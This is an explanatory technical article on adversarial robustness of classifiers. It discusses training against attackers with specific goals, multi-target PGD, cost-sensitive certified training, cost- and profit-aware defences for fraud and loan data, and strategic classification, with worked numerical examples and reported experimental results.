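The right half of the argument for strategic training depends on the second assumption too, because without a rule for ties, narrowing the attacker's goals guarantees the defender nothing. An attacker who wants "speed limit" gains zero from the three stop signs that can become "yield" but not "speed limit", whatever he does to them, so maximising utility doesn't determine whether he alters them. If he altered them anyway and turned them into "yield", the number of errors he causes would rise from 1 to 4. An attacker with an all-zero matrix who resolved every tie in the most harmful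 way would be indistinguishable from the adversary.

The rule is reasonable because altering a sign or rewriting an e-mail takes effort and risks discovery. Even a little effort or risk is enough to discourage an attacker from making a useless change.

However, the attacker has to know that a change is useless before he will decide against it. With full knowledge of the classifier, he can work out in advance that a certain stop sign will never be classified as "speed limit", and leave it alone. Most of the phishers that Apruzzese and colleagues studied seemed to be guessing. An attacker who guesses may put a sticker on the sign hoping for "speed limit" and sometimes get "yield", an error that strategic training did not prepare the classifier for. A filter with two classes doesn't have this problem, since a failed attempt to get spam through leaves the message correctly labelled as spam. With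 more classes, assuming full knowledge can understate the danger from the attacker in strategic training, whereas it overstates the danger in standard adversarial training.

### Types of attacker

With ten classes, a utility matrix has 90 off-diagonal cells. Few defenders could fill in each one, so Ehrenberg and colleagues define some simple types of attacker.

A *k-hot* attacker has $k$ target classes for each true class and values them equally. A 1-hot attacker might want every stop sign read as "speed limit" and every yield sign read as "no entry". With ten classes, a 9-hot attacker targets every wrong class, so raising $k$ from 1 to 9 moves the attacker from a narrow goal to the worst case.

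Semantic and anti-semantic attackers choose their targets by the meaning of the classes. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. A semantic attacker gains when the classifier confuses classes within a group, such as a dog with a cat, and an anti-semantic attacker gains when it confuses classes from different groups, such as a dog with a truck. For a photograph of a dog, the semantic attacker has five targets and the anti-semantic one has four. Despite the similar numbers, the semantic attacker's task is probably easier, because dogs look more like cats than like trucks. If so, the semantic attacker resembles the person who wanted "yield" in the road-sign example, and the anti-semantic attacker the one who wanted "speed limit". Knowing that the attacker is semantic may then help a defender very little.

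Defenders could form such groups without knowing anything about a particular attacker. For example, a city that operates traffic cameras can reason that someone who wants to cause accidents will prefer errors that change how a car behaves, so it can group speed limits within 10 km/h of each other.

An attacker with a preference order ranks the classes from best to worst and pushes each input to the highest-ranked class he can reach. The correct class is part of this ranking and need not be the lowest. For example, a saboteur who wants cars to slow down as little as possible might rank "speed limit" above "yield" and "yield" above "stop". Suppose the classifier misreads an unaltered yield sign as "stop". If the saboteur can't reach "speed limit" but can reach "yield", he will change the sign so that the classifier reads it correctly. Strategic error can therefore be lower than clean error,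 so the left half of the inequality no longer holds. The right half still holds because the adversary finds every error that an allowed change can produce.

### The training algorithm

The attacker's utility, like an error count, has no slope for PGD to follow. Raising the cross-entropy loss instead doesn't solve the problem, because a search that raises the loss on "stop" will go towards whichever wrong class is nearest. On the one stop sign that can become either "yield" or "speed limit", the search may well end at "yield", so an attacker who wants "speed limit" fails even though an alteration that produces it exists.

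Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore use a multi-target attack, which searches towards the classes that the attacker would gain from. Its predecessor is MultiTargeted, which Gowal, Uesato and colleagues designed for an untargeted attacker (*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, 2019). Like Robey and colleagues' BETA, MultiTargeted searches towards each wrong class in turn by raising that class's score relative to the correct class's.

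Gowal and colleagues illustrate the benefit of MultiTargeted with a single-number input and a linear classifier with three classes. Lowering the number can change the prediction to one wrong class, while raising it favours the other wrong class but never by enough to change the prediction. Ordinary PGD starts at a random point and moves towards whichever wrong class scores higher there, so it goes the wrong way half the time. With two attempts, it finds the error with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. MultiTargeted uses one attempt for each wrong class and always finds it.

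For linear classifiers and a convex perturbation set, such as a norm ball, Gowal and colleagues proved that one attempt per wrong class is always enough to find an error if one exists. They also tested ordinary PGD with two attempts on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. It found an error in 96.2% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.4% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. The proof does not cover neural networks, but on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted lowered the measured adversarial accuracy to 44.0%.

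Strategic training limits the targets to classes with a positive gain in the true class's row of the utility matrix. When the algorithm samples an image of a stop sign, it searches towards each of these classes in the "stop" row and keeps the result that is best for the attacker. If the row contains only zeros, the image stays unchanged.

This requires one search per target, so a 1-hot attacker needs one per image, while an untargeted one on ImageNet would need 999. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the targets to the few wrong classes with the highest scores, which would make even the untargeted version practical.

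With an uncertainty set, the algorithm must also find the most damaging matrix. Suppose the defender knows only that the attacker is 1-hot and that there are ten classes. The attacker can have any of nine targets for each true class, which makes $9^{10}$ possible matrices, about 3.5 billion. But only the "stop" row affects what happens to stop signs, and the choice of target for stop signs doesn't restrict the choice for any other class. The defender can therefore find the most damaging target for each class separately, which takes 90 comparisons.

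For sets with more structure, the defender can train against a single representative matrix instead of the whole set. Giving a 0–1 attacker an additional target never reduces the number of errors he causes. If the defender knows only that the attacker wants some or all of the errors within the animal group, the matrix with a 1 for every such error is at least as damaging as any other in the set.

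The shortcut is less exact if no single attacker wants every error in the combined matrix. Suppose a classifier can be made to mistake three of ten signs for "yield" and two others for "speed limit". A defender who expects an attacker to want only one of these outcomes should prepare for at most three errors, but the combined matrix produces five. Five is correct if both kinds of attacker may appear. If only one will, the combined matrix restores some of the conservatism that the method is meant to remove, although it still excludes errors that neither attacker wants.

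Ehrenberg and colleagues also add randomly chosen target classes to the attack during training. This trains the network against some errors outside the assumed goals, so strategic training is in practice a little more conservative than its objective implies.

Changing the search for adversarial examples could also affect a comparison with standard adversarial training. A multi-target attack that targets every wrong class is close to BETA, which regained some clean accuracy without changing the attacker's goal. To isolate the effect of the goal, an experiment needs to use the same kind of search for the standard adversary and for the attacker with a narrower goal.

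### When only one class attacks

Tsipras and colleagues analysed a 900-feature problem in which the attacker alters inputs of both classes. Changing the problem so that he alters inputs of only one class can show how much it might help to build his goal into training. The version below makes this change and is an illustration, not a published result.

If the two classes are legitimate mail and spam, and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ as before, the average of the weak features is centred on $\eta$ for legitimate mail and $-\eta$ for spam, with a standard deviation of $\eta/3$. An adversary who can shift each feature by $\eta$ makes the weak features useless, so a robust classifier can rely only on the strong feature, which gives 70% accuracy.

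A spammer with the same budget has no reason to alter legitimate mail. He moves the spam from $-\eta$ to zero, but the legitimate messages stay at $\eta$, so the centres are three standard deviations apart. The defender can put the threshold at $\eta/2$, 1.5 standard deviations from each centre, for an accuracy of 93.3% under attack. When nobody attacks, the spam returns to $-\eta$ and almost never crosses the threshold, so clean accuracy is 96.7%. If the defender instead assumed an adversary who also alters legitimate mail, clean accuracy would be almost 27 points lower.

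The advantage depends on the budget. If the attacker can shift the features by $s$, an adversary reduces the distance between the centres by $2s$ and a spammer by $s$, so the spammer needs twice the budget to do the same damage. The table shows the best accuracy that the weak features alone can provide under attack.

| Allowed shift | Adversary alters both classes | Spammer alters only spam |
|---|---|---|
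| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| $\eta/2$ | 93.3% | 98.8% |
| $\eta$ | 50% | 93.3% |
| $3\eta/2$ | 50% | 77.3% |
| $2\eta$ | 50% | 50% |

With a shift of $2\eta$, the spammer can make the weak features of his messages look exactly like those of legitimate mail, so they no longer help the defender. The defender is back to the 70% he gets from the strong feature alone, whatever he knows about the attacker's aims.

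When the attacker's budget is small, knowing the goal improves resistance but doesn't raise clean accuracy. For a shift of $\eta/2$, a defender who fears an adversary leaves the threshold at zero and keeps a clean accuracy of 99.9%. A defender who expects a spammer moves it to $\eta/4$, which raises accuracy against the spammer from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowers clean accuracy to 99.4%, for the same reason as in the chatbot filter. The large gain in clean accuracy appears only where the worst-case assumption would make the defender abandon the weak features.

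The errors also affect different people. At a shift of $\eta$, the defender who expects a spammer blocks 6.7% of legitimate messages, and on days without attacks these are nearly all of the filter's errors. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes this trade-off for filters in general. It lists spam, malware, insurance claims and financial fraud as problems where attackers target only one class, and proposes building that asymmetry into the network.

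Pfrommer and colleagues' network computes a score for the sensitive class, such as malware, that is by design a convex function of a file's features. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the slope at a given file limits how fast any alteration can lower its score. If the score exceeds the threshold by 0.6 and the slope is 2, no change smaller than 0.3 can make the file pass as harmless. (This ignores how much the feature computation magnifies a change.) Harmless files get no such guarantee, because a convex function can rise faster than its tangent. The researchers accept this because nobody in their threat model wants a harmless file blocked. The defender can extend the guarantee for malware by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms, and a low enough threshold blocks every file.

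## How well does training against an attacker's goals work, and what if they are guessed wrong?

The main evidence on strategic training comes from the experiments that Ehrenberg and colleagues published alongside the method. They trained three network architectures, including ResNet-18 and VGG, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German road sign photographs in 43 classes. The simulated attacker had the usual budget of 8/255 and, in the tests, searched for errors with 20 steps of PGD. Knowing the attacker's exact target improved accuracy considerably, but knowing it only roughly sometimes brought no improvement.

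### When the defender knows the goal

After ordinary training, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.1% and an adversarial accuracy of zero. Adversarial training changed these figures to 79.8% and 45.5%. Against an attacker with narrower aims, the adversarially trained network's accuracy lies between 45.5% and 79.8%. A fair test of strategic training therefore has to compare the strategically and adversarially trained networks against the same attacker. Comparing a strategic accuracy with the 45.5% would credit the training method with an improvement that comes from the attacker's narrower aims.

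Against attackers with a single known target for each class, strategic training gained about 6 to 10 percentage points over adversarial training. To achieve this on CIFAR-10, the defender has to identify which ten of the 90 possible errors the attacker wants.

The semantic and anti-semantic attackers are a more realistic test, because the defender needs to know only whether the attacker wants confusions within a group of classes or between groups. With six animal classes and four vehicle classes, there are 90 possible errors. An adversary wants all of them, a semantic attacker wants the 42 within a group, and an anti-semantic attacker wants the 48 between groups. Training a ResNet-18 against the semantic attacker nevertheless preserved no more clean accuracy than training it against an adversary.

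| Attacker assumed in training | Kinds of error he wants | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 90 | 93.1% |
| Semantic | 42 of 90 | 78.9% |
| Adversary | 90 of 90 | 79.8% |

The 0.9-point difference between the last two rows is too small to show that semantic training is worse. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, which gives each of these accuracies a standard error of about 0.4 points, and a second training run could move them further. There is also no sign of a gain, probably because the 42 errors include the easy ones, such as taking a cat for a dog, so ignoring the other 48 helps little. Ehrenberg and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on how the attacker's incentives relate to the structure of the task.

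Anti-semantic training brought no gain for the VGG network on CIFAR-100, although by the same reasoning it should do better, since it lets the classifier ignore the easy confusions. The way the classes are grouped may partly explain this. CIFAR-100 sorts its hundred classes into 20 groups of five, so an attacker who wants any class outside the true one's group would have 95 of the 99 possible targets, which is almost the standard adversary. Grouping can't explain why VGG in particular failed to benefit, though, so the architecture probably matters as well.

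These results support the second premise of the complaint against adversarial training, that some of the lost accuracy comes from resisting attacks nobody wants to make. They also show that the number of unwanted errors is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost this way.

### When the guess is wrong

A defender may prepare for one goal and face an attacker with another. The table shows how much this can affect accuracy under attack in the example with dogs, cats and trucks, where the attacker can reverse only the features that separate dogs from cats.

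| Defender prepares for | Attacker confuses animals with vehicles | Attacker confuses dogs with cats |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of animals with vehicles | 99.9% | 33.4% |
| Any error | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The narrow defence gains 33 points if the guess is right and loses 33 if it is wrong, because the classifier then relies on features that the attacker can exploit. The opposite mistake does no harm here, because a defender who expects dogs to be confused with cats ends up with the same classifier as one who fears any error. That classifier also withstands an attacker who wants animals taken for vehicles.

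In one of several tests of wrong guesses in their image experiments, Ehrenberg and colleagues trained a network against one single-target attacker and then exposed it to the worst of the others. This needs a separate test because accuracy against such an attacker can't be worked out precisely from adversarial accuracy. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18, an adversary turns 34.3% of the test images from right to wrong. Each of those images can be pushed into at least one of nine wrong classes, so an attacker who uses the most productive target for each true class must succeed on at least a ninth of them, or 3.8% of all test images, and at most on all of them. The network's accuracy against its worst single-target attacker could thus be anywhere from 45.5% to 76.0%.

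In a second test, the attacker knows which target classes the defender left unprotected and aims for those. This is a sensible test for any classifier that stays in use for long, since attackers can find its weak spots by trial and error. In the single-target test, an attacker whose goals the defender did not anticipate may still happen to choose a difficult target. The second test removes that chance protection.

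The defender can hedge by adding randomly chosen targets, and a parameter controls how much he hedges, from not at all to something close to the standard worst case. Suppose he expects one target and adds two of the other eight at random each time an image comes up. Each unexpected target then appears in a quarter of the attacks on that image, so over 100 passes through the data, the network trains against each one about 25 times per image and against the expected target 100 times. This hedging adds some resistance to every error, but it loses some of the accuracy that the narrow goal was supposed to save.

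Broad goals and hedging also require more computation. Adversarial training with a seven-step search needs eight gradient computations per image, seven to alter the image and one to adjust the network. Strategic training against a single target needs the same number. A full search for the anti-semantic attacker on CIFAR-10 covers 4.8 targets per image on average, so it needs about 35 computations, more than four times as many. On CIFAR-100, a search towards all 99 wrong classes would need almost 700. The searches can run in parallel, so the elapsed time need not grow as fast.

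### Learning the goal from past attacks

A defender who has records of earlier attacks may be able to infer the attacker's goals from them instead of guessing. Ehrenberg and colleagues consider this approach, as well as attackers who rank the classes by preference instead of having a list of targets. The two topics are related because such a ranking is easy to misread from an attacker's past actions.

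In the example with ten stop signs, the attacker who prefers "speed limit" but also accepts "yield" produces one "speed limit" and three "yields". These counts depend as much on what the classifier allowed him to do as on what he wanted, so a defender who relies on them would wrongly conclude that he mostly wants "yield". If the defender then retrains the network to resist "yield", "speed limit" may become easier for the attacker to reach.

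An attacker who wants only "yield" and one who wants any error could leave identical records, with four signs misread as "yield". To tell them apart, the defender needs cases where the attacker could not cause a "yield" error but could cause another. The attacker who wants any error would cause it, while the other would leave the sign alone. But the records don't show attacks that never happened, so the defender would have to know which inputs the attacker considered and passed over.

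An attacker's goal is easier to infer when the error itself reveals the motive. Phishing pages, for example, are all designed to pass as legitimate, so a defender can rely on that pattern with more confidence than on a count of road-sign errors.

### A sign that the test attack was too weak

On GTSRB, an ordinary VGG network scored 15.4% against the adversary and 5.8% against the semantic attacker. These figures can't both be right, because an adversary can always do at least as much damage as an attacker with narrower aims. The network's true adversarial accuracy is therefore at most 5.8%, and the search for any error missed one that existed on at least 9.6% of test images.

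The likely cause is that ordinary PGD, unlike a multi-target attack, doesn't target a particular class and can stall when a network is extremely confident. An ordinary network that classifies road signs accurately is likely to be very confident.

Earlier research had found the same weakness on other networks. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) measured an adversarial accuracy of 61.1% for its strongest network under untargeted PGD, but 56.3% when the attack searched towards each class separately. Both attacks used 200 steps, but the untargeted one had 20 random starting points in total and the other had 20 per class. More attempts alone don't explain the difference, because untargeted PGD with 1,000 starting points and 100 steps was slightly less effective than with 20 and 200. Gowal and colleagues likewise found that their MultiTargeted attack with one start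 per class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts.

The choice of loss matters too. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared several losses and found none reliable on its own. A loss based on the difference between class scores was best on average, but cross-entropy beat it on some networks. Switching between losses during one search worked better than using any one alone. Croce and Hein had already compared targeted and untargeted versions of two of the four attacks in AutoAttack and chosen the targeted ones, although the untargeted ones did better on MNIST's handwritten digits.

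Testing with a weak attack overstates some networks' robustness much more than others'. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the multi-target search lowered the measured accuracy by only 1.8 points, so the 45.5% for the ResNet-18 is probably close. For the ordinary VGG network on road signs, the error is at least 9.6 points, which is as large as the best gains reported for strategic training.

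This makes another GTSRB result hard to interpret. Some strategically trained networks had a higher adversarial accuracy than adversarially trained ones, even though only the latter were prepared for an adversary. The strategically trained networks may really have been more robust, if the multi-target search found stronger alterations during training and the search used in adversarial training missed too many errors. Or the untargeted test attack may have missed more of the strategically trained networks' errors, making them look more robust than they were. The accuracies alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

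If the second explanation is right, the experiments understate the risk of a wrong guess. A strategically trained network may still make errors in the classes it wasn't trained to defend, and an attack that misses those errors makes the network look safer than it is. Overestimating both networks' robustness by the same amount would matter less for choosing between the two methods, because the difference between them would stay the same.

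The gains against known targets are less exposed to this problem, since the target sets the direction of the search. But part of the gains may come from changing the search rather than the goal. Robey and colleagues' BETA gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy from a better search alone, and an effect of similar size here would explain less than half of a 6-to-10-point gain.

A simple way to correct the test figures would be to count an image as an adversarial error if any of the attacks, targeted or untargeted, makes the network misclassify it. This would reduce the VGG network's adversarial accuracy to 5.8% or less, and strategic accuracy could no longer fall below adversarial accuracy. Running AutoAttack on the saved networks would test them more thoroughly, because it adds searches that don't depend on cross-entropy.

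### Would the gains carry over?

The attackers in these experiments are programs that pursue an assigned goal, have full access to the network and stay within the 8/255 limit. This setup is suitable for isolating the effect of a goal because the experimenter knows each attacker's goal exactly. The experiments do not test whether a defender could specify a real attacker's goals accurately enough to benefit. They also do not cover attackers who guess and cause errors they didn't intend, or visible changes to a road sign, such as stickers.

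The networks are small by current standards. On unaltered images, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is nearly 14 points more accurate than the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and only about a point less accurate than a smaller ordinary network of the same family. That second gap leaves little accuracy to recover, so knowing the attacker's goal may no longer help much on these images. It could still help under attack, where the leading network is much less accurate. Nobody appears to have tried strategic training at that scale.

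The experiments appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but there seems to be no published replication or direct follow-up as of October 2026. The nearest later work is *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), which trains a small neural network to anticipate people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision. One demonstration uses points in a plane, with a ball of positive examples and an equal number of negative ones close by on one side. Ordinary training draws a boundary that the negative points can easily cross. One of the strategic training methods moves the boundary further from them, so it is harder to cross.

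That result supports the general idea that a network can learn to anticipate self-interested changes to its inputs. It doesn't test the more specific claim about images, because there are only two classes and everyone wants the favourable one, so the defender can't guess the target wrong.

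## What other methods model an attacker's costs, gains and beliefs?

Strategic training requires the defender to specify which errors an attacker wants, and it assumes the attacker can make any change in the perturbation set at no cost. Other methods need different information: how much each error would hurt the defender, what an attack costs and earns, or what the attacker believes about the classifier. Most of them are older than strategic training. Their inventors often worked on fraud and spam, where the money involved makes people's motives easier to infer than in image classification.

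### Harm to the defender

Defenders usually know their own losses better than an attacker's wishes. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, therefore start from a cost matrix. It is laid out like a utility matrix, but the cell $C_{jj'}$ holds the harm to the defender when an attacker makes the classifier misclassify an input of class $j$ as class $j'$. For a malware filter, the matrix might have a 1 for malware classified as harmless and a 0 for harmless files classified as malware.

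Their method builds on certified training, which aims to prove that no allowed change causes an error, whereas PGD searches for one that does. The network cannot mistake an image of class $j$ for a wrong class $j'$ if the score of $j$ stays above the score of $j'$ under every allowed change. The smallest lead of $j$ over $j'$ is too hard to compute exactly, so the method computes a lower bound on it, $J(x, j, j')$, using a larger and simpler set of scores that includes every one the network could produce. A positive bound proves that the error is impossible, but an image with a negative bound may still be safe. Certified figures therefore understate a network's robustness, while figures from PGD overstate it.

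Zhang and Evans add these bounds to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \alpha\sum_{j}\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j'\neq j}C_{jj'}\,e^{-J(x_i,j,j')}\Big).$$

The first term is the average loss on the $N$ unaltered images. The second penalises errors that the method can't rule out, averaged over the $N_j$ images of each class, and the defender sets its weight with $\alpha$. If an error has a cost of 1, a guaranteed lead of 2 adds 0.13 to the penalty and a lead of −2 adds 2.13. If the cost is 10, a lead of 2 adds 0.86, so training continues to increase the lead. An error with a cost of 0 adds nothing to the penalty.

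On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, standard certified training left 10.08% of fours without a guarantee against being read as nines. Training for this one error reduced that share to 1.02%. When training targeted half of the 90 possible errors (any misreading of an odd digit), the share without a guarantee fell only from 14.45% to 9.97%. Clean accuracy stayed between 96% and 98%.

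Costs can also depend on the size of the error. In one test, loosely based on cheque forgery, only misreading a digit as a larger one mattered, and the cost was the square of the difference. Reading a 1 as a 9 cost 64, and reading it as a 2 cost 1. The average cost of the errors that the method couldn't rule out fell from 2.245 to 0.947 per image.

The budget for CIFAR-10 was only 2/255, and the standard certified network had a clean accuracy of 68.2%. The table gives the clean accuracy of five cost-sensitive networks and the share of relevant images for which each method could not rule out a costly error.

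| Errors that matter | Clean accuracy | No guarantee, standard training | No guarantee, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog read as bird | 72.1% | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Dog read as anything else | 69.3% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Anything else read as ship | 75.2% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Animal read as vehicle | 73.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Vehicle read as animal | 72.4% | 12.1% | 8.0% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, by up to seven points. This suggests that resisting unimportant errors lowers accuracy, though some of the gain may come from an extra term in the training loss. The standard network minimised only a certified loss, while the cost-sensitive ones also had a separate term for unaltered images and a tuned $\alpha$. Training with the same formula and a cost of 1 for every error would separate the two effects. Zhang and Evans also acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are toy datasets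 with no obvious costs, and that certified training works only on small networks.

Harm to the defender and gain to the attacker can be roughly equal, as when a cheque forger gains what the bank loses, but with road signs they differ. In the earlier example of ten stop signs, an attacker can turn four into "yield", or one of those four into "speed limit" instead. If a "yield" error does 1 unit of harm and a "speed limit" error does 10, an attacker who only wants "yield" does 4 units of harm. One who wants to do the most harm does 13, by turning one sign into "speed limit" and three into "yield". Zhang and Evans's measure would give 14, because it adds up the harm from every class that a sign could be turned into, although an attacker can pick only one for each sign.

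A cost matrix still assumes the worst about the attacker's motives. It protects against every error that would harm the defender, whether or not anybody wants to cause it, and gives up protection only against errors the defender wouldn't mind. Misjudging the attacker's aims therefore doesn't weaken the protection, but misjudging the defender's own losses can, for example if the matrix has a 0 for an error that later causes an accident. The drawback is that the defender still has to make sacrifices to prevent harmful errors that no attacker would attempt.

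### The attacker's budget and profit

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) measures an attacker's changes by how much money they cost him. In a photograph, all the numbers are of the same kind, so a limit of 8/255 on changes means the same thing for each. A record of a card payment might contain an amount, an e-mail domain and a type of phone. Nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a larger change than adding a dollar to the amount, but a fraudster knows what each would cost him.

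They define three quantities. The cost $c(x, x')$ is what the attacker spends to turn record $x$ into $x'$, usually the sum of what he spends on each feature. The gain $g(x)$ is what he receives if the altered record gets past the classifier. The utility is the difference between them, $g(x) - c(x,x')$. A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every record. A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if his utility is at least some margin $\tau$. If he can't change the gain by altering the record, his condition is

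$$g(x) - c(x,x') \ge \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(x,x') \le g(x) - \tau,$$

so he also has a budget, but a different one for each record. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer followed a similar rule, except that every message was worth the same to him.

A fraudster who wants a profit of at least \$50 will spend up to \$150 to disguise a fraudulent payment of \$200 and up to \$1,950 to disguise one of \$2,000. He could buy a fresh e-mail account and a second-hand phone for \$100, or an old customer account with a genuine purchase history for \$600. The \$100 disguise is worthwhile for both payments, but the \$600 disguise is worthwhile only for the larger one.

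No single budget suits this case. If the defender trains against attackers who spend up to \$150, the detector may miss \$2,000 payments from old accounts. If the defender raises the budget to \$1,950 for every record, the detector also learns to resist \$600 disguises of \$200 payments. A fraudster would lose \$400 on each of those, so any accuracy given up to stop them is wasted. Training with a budget for each record avoids both mistakes:

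$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta:\ c(x,\,x+\delta)\,\le\,\max(g(x)-\tau,\,0)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

This is the standard minimax objective, except that the perturbation set depends on what the record is worth. The attacker's gain affects only the size of that set, and he still raises the loss as much as he can within it.

PGD moves in small steps, but a feature such as phone type has no values between Android and iPhone. During training, Kireev and colleagues therefore let the search move part of the way, to a record that is, for example, 70% Android and 30% iPhone, at a proportional cost. The set of allowed changes then includes every change the attacker can afford and many that nobody could make, so the training is a little more conservative than the threat model. For testing, they use a slower search that makes only possible changes, one feature at a time,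 and picks the change with the greatest effect relative to its cost.

They used three datasets. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a classifier that ignores every feature an attacker could change.

| Dataset | Task | Records | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Detect automated accounts | 3,400 | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEECIS | Detect fraudulent payments | 600,000 | 75.5% | 68.5% |
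| HomeCredit | Predict loan defaults | 300,000 | 68.0% | 55.6% |

A classifier that ignores these features is immune to every attack in the threat model, so a defence is worth having only if it's more accurate than that classifier. On TwitterBot, ignoring the features lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, which leaves nothing to improve, so Kireev and colleagues tested their defences only on the other two datasets. This comparison is useful for anyone who plans to train a robust classifier on records, but it can't be made for photographs because an attacker can change every pixel.

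Training worked fairly well when the defender assumed the right kind of attacker. Fraudsters with a fixed budget made money on IEEECIS only if they spent more than the defender had planned for. On HomeCredit, training against applicants who wanted a profit of at least a million reduced successful attacks by 40% without lowering accuracy.

The more interesting tests pitted classifiers against a kind of attacker they weren't trained for. Training for profit-seekers also helped against attackers with a fixed budget, on both datasets. Training for a fixed budget, the same for every record, did worse against profit-seekers. It helped on IEEECIS, but with a budget of \$30 it reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the changeable features would have been better. On HomeCredit it helped little, and with a budget of 4,000 the attackers' average profit was higher than without any defence. Kireev and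 colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective should prepare for profit-seekers.

The rise in average profit doesn't show that the attackers earned more overall, because the average covers only successful attacks. Suppose a fraudster spends \$100 on each disguise and gets two payments of \$200 and one of \$2,000 past the detector. His profits are \$100, \$100 and \$1,900, an average of \$700. If training then blocks the two small payments, his average profit rises to \$1,900, although his total falls from \$2,100 to \$1,900. We would expect an equal budget to have this effect, since it stops the attacks that are worth least. The result does show that the training left valuable attacks open.

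The defender has to estimate the attacker's costs and gains. Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound on the costs is enough, because a detector that resists attackers with cheap disguises also resists those who pay more. By the same logic, the defender should estimate the gains generously and assume that the attacker is content with a small profit. When the defender underestimated the attacker's budget, training for 10 when it was 1,000, the attacker made a high profit. But every cautious estimate enlarges the perturbation set, which increases the loss of accuracy that the method is meant to limit.

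### People who want a favourable decision

The people who alter HomeCredit records are loan applicants, many of whom would repay. Strategic classification is the study of such people. In the basic game, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) described in *Strategic Classification*, an institution publishes its classifier before people decide whether to change their features. Kireev and colleagues note that researchers in this field don't regard these people as adversaries and typically assume that the gain depends only on the decision, so a large loan counts as worth no more than a small one.

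Suppose, for example, that a lender uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan, and that applicants with a true score of at least 600 repay while the rest do not. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising the score by a point costs 0.02, for instance by opening accounts that serve no other purpose. Applicants will then raise their scores by up to 50 points if that gets them the loan. If the lender sets the threshold at 600, it accepts everyone with a true score of 550 or more, including many who won't repay.

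The lender can fix this by raising the threshold to 650. Applicants with a true score of 600 can just reach it and those below can't, so the decisions are again perfectly accurate. Hardt and colleagues showed that a learner that knows the applicants' cost function can efficiently come close to the best possible accuracy for a broad class of such functions. For arbitrary cost functions, the problem is computationally hard.

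With the accurate threshold, an applicant with a true score of 640, who would repay, has to spend 0.2 to get the loan, and one with 605 has to spend 0.9, nearly all that the loan is worth. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the social burden as the average amount that qualified people must spend to be accepted. If the qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly from 600 to 700, half of them have to spend 0.5 on average, so the burden is 0.25 per qualified applicant. At the old threshold of 600 it was zero. The paper shows that this conflict is general, with the burden growing as the institution protects itself better against strategic changes.

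Accuracy figures don't include this burden. The lender's classifier is 100% accurate after everyone has adapted, but only because qualified applicants between 600 and 650 make the effort to adapt. If nobody adapted, the same threshold would reject all of them, and clean accuracy would be lower.

The institution has to estimate what changes cost and how much people value the decision, and errors in either direction do harm. Suppose it trains for increases of 50 points when applicants can manage only 20. The threshold of 650 then rejects everyone with a true score between 600 and 630, all of whom would have repaid. A fraud detector that underestimates the attacker's costs makes a similar mistake, but in lending the mistake hurts the people the institution wants to accept. An estimate can also be right for some applicants and wrong for others. If raising a score costs one group twice as much,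 its members can gain only 25 points, and those with true scores between 600 and 625 are denied a loan that equally reliable applicants from another group receive. Milli and colleagues found that such differences in costs can widen existing inequalities.

In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) dropped the assumption that everyone wants the same decision. Their model allows for many kinds of interest, including those of people who want the classifier to be right. For example, a job seeker might rewrite a CV to help a recommendation system suggest suitable jobs. Adversarial training would teach the system to ignore such changes, although they carry useful information. How much harm this does depends on how many of the people who alter their inputs are trying to help, and the worst-case assumption is that none are.

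### What each side knows about the other

All of these methods assume the defender can put numbers on the attacker's costs or gains. Game theory offers several methods for cases where the two sides know less about each other. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) review them in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, but they also advocate one of them.

In Brückner and Scheffer's prediction games, the defender chooses a classifier's parameters, the attacker chooses how to transform the data, and each minimises his own costs. The attacker's costs needn't be the negative of the defender's. If they are, and the attacker moves second within a norm ball, the game is standard adversarial training. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), the attacker sees the classifier before he acts. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012), written with Kanzow,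 both move at the same time and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither can lower his costs by changing only his own choice.

Brückner and colleagues worked out when such an equilibrium exists and is unique. Uniqueness matters because a defender who prepares for one equilibrium may meet an attacker who plays another. The game of chicken, which Rios Insua and colleagues use as an example in another context, has two equilibria. In each, one player yields and gets −2 while the other holds firm and gets 1. If each player follows the equilibrium they prefer, neither yields and both get −4.

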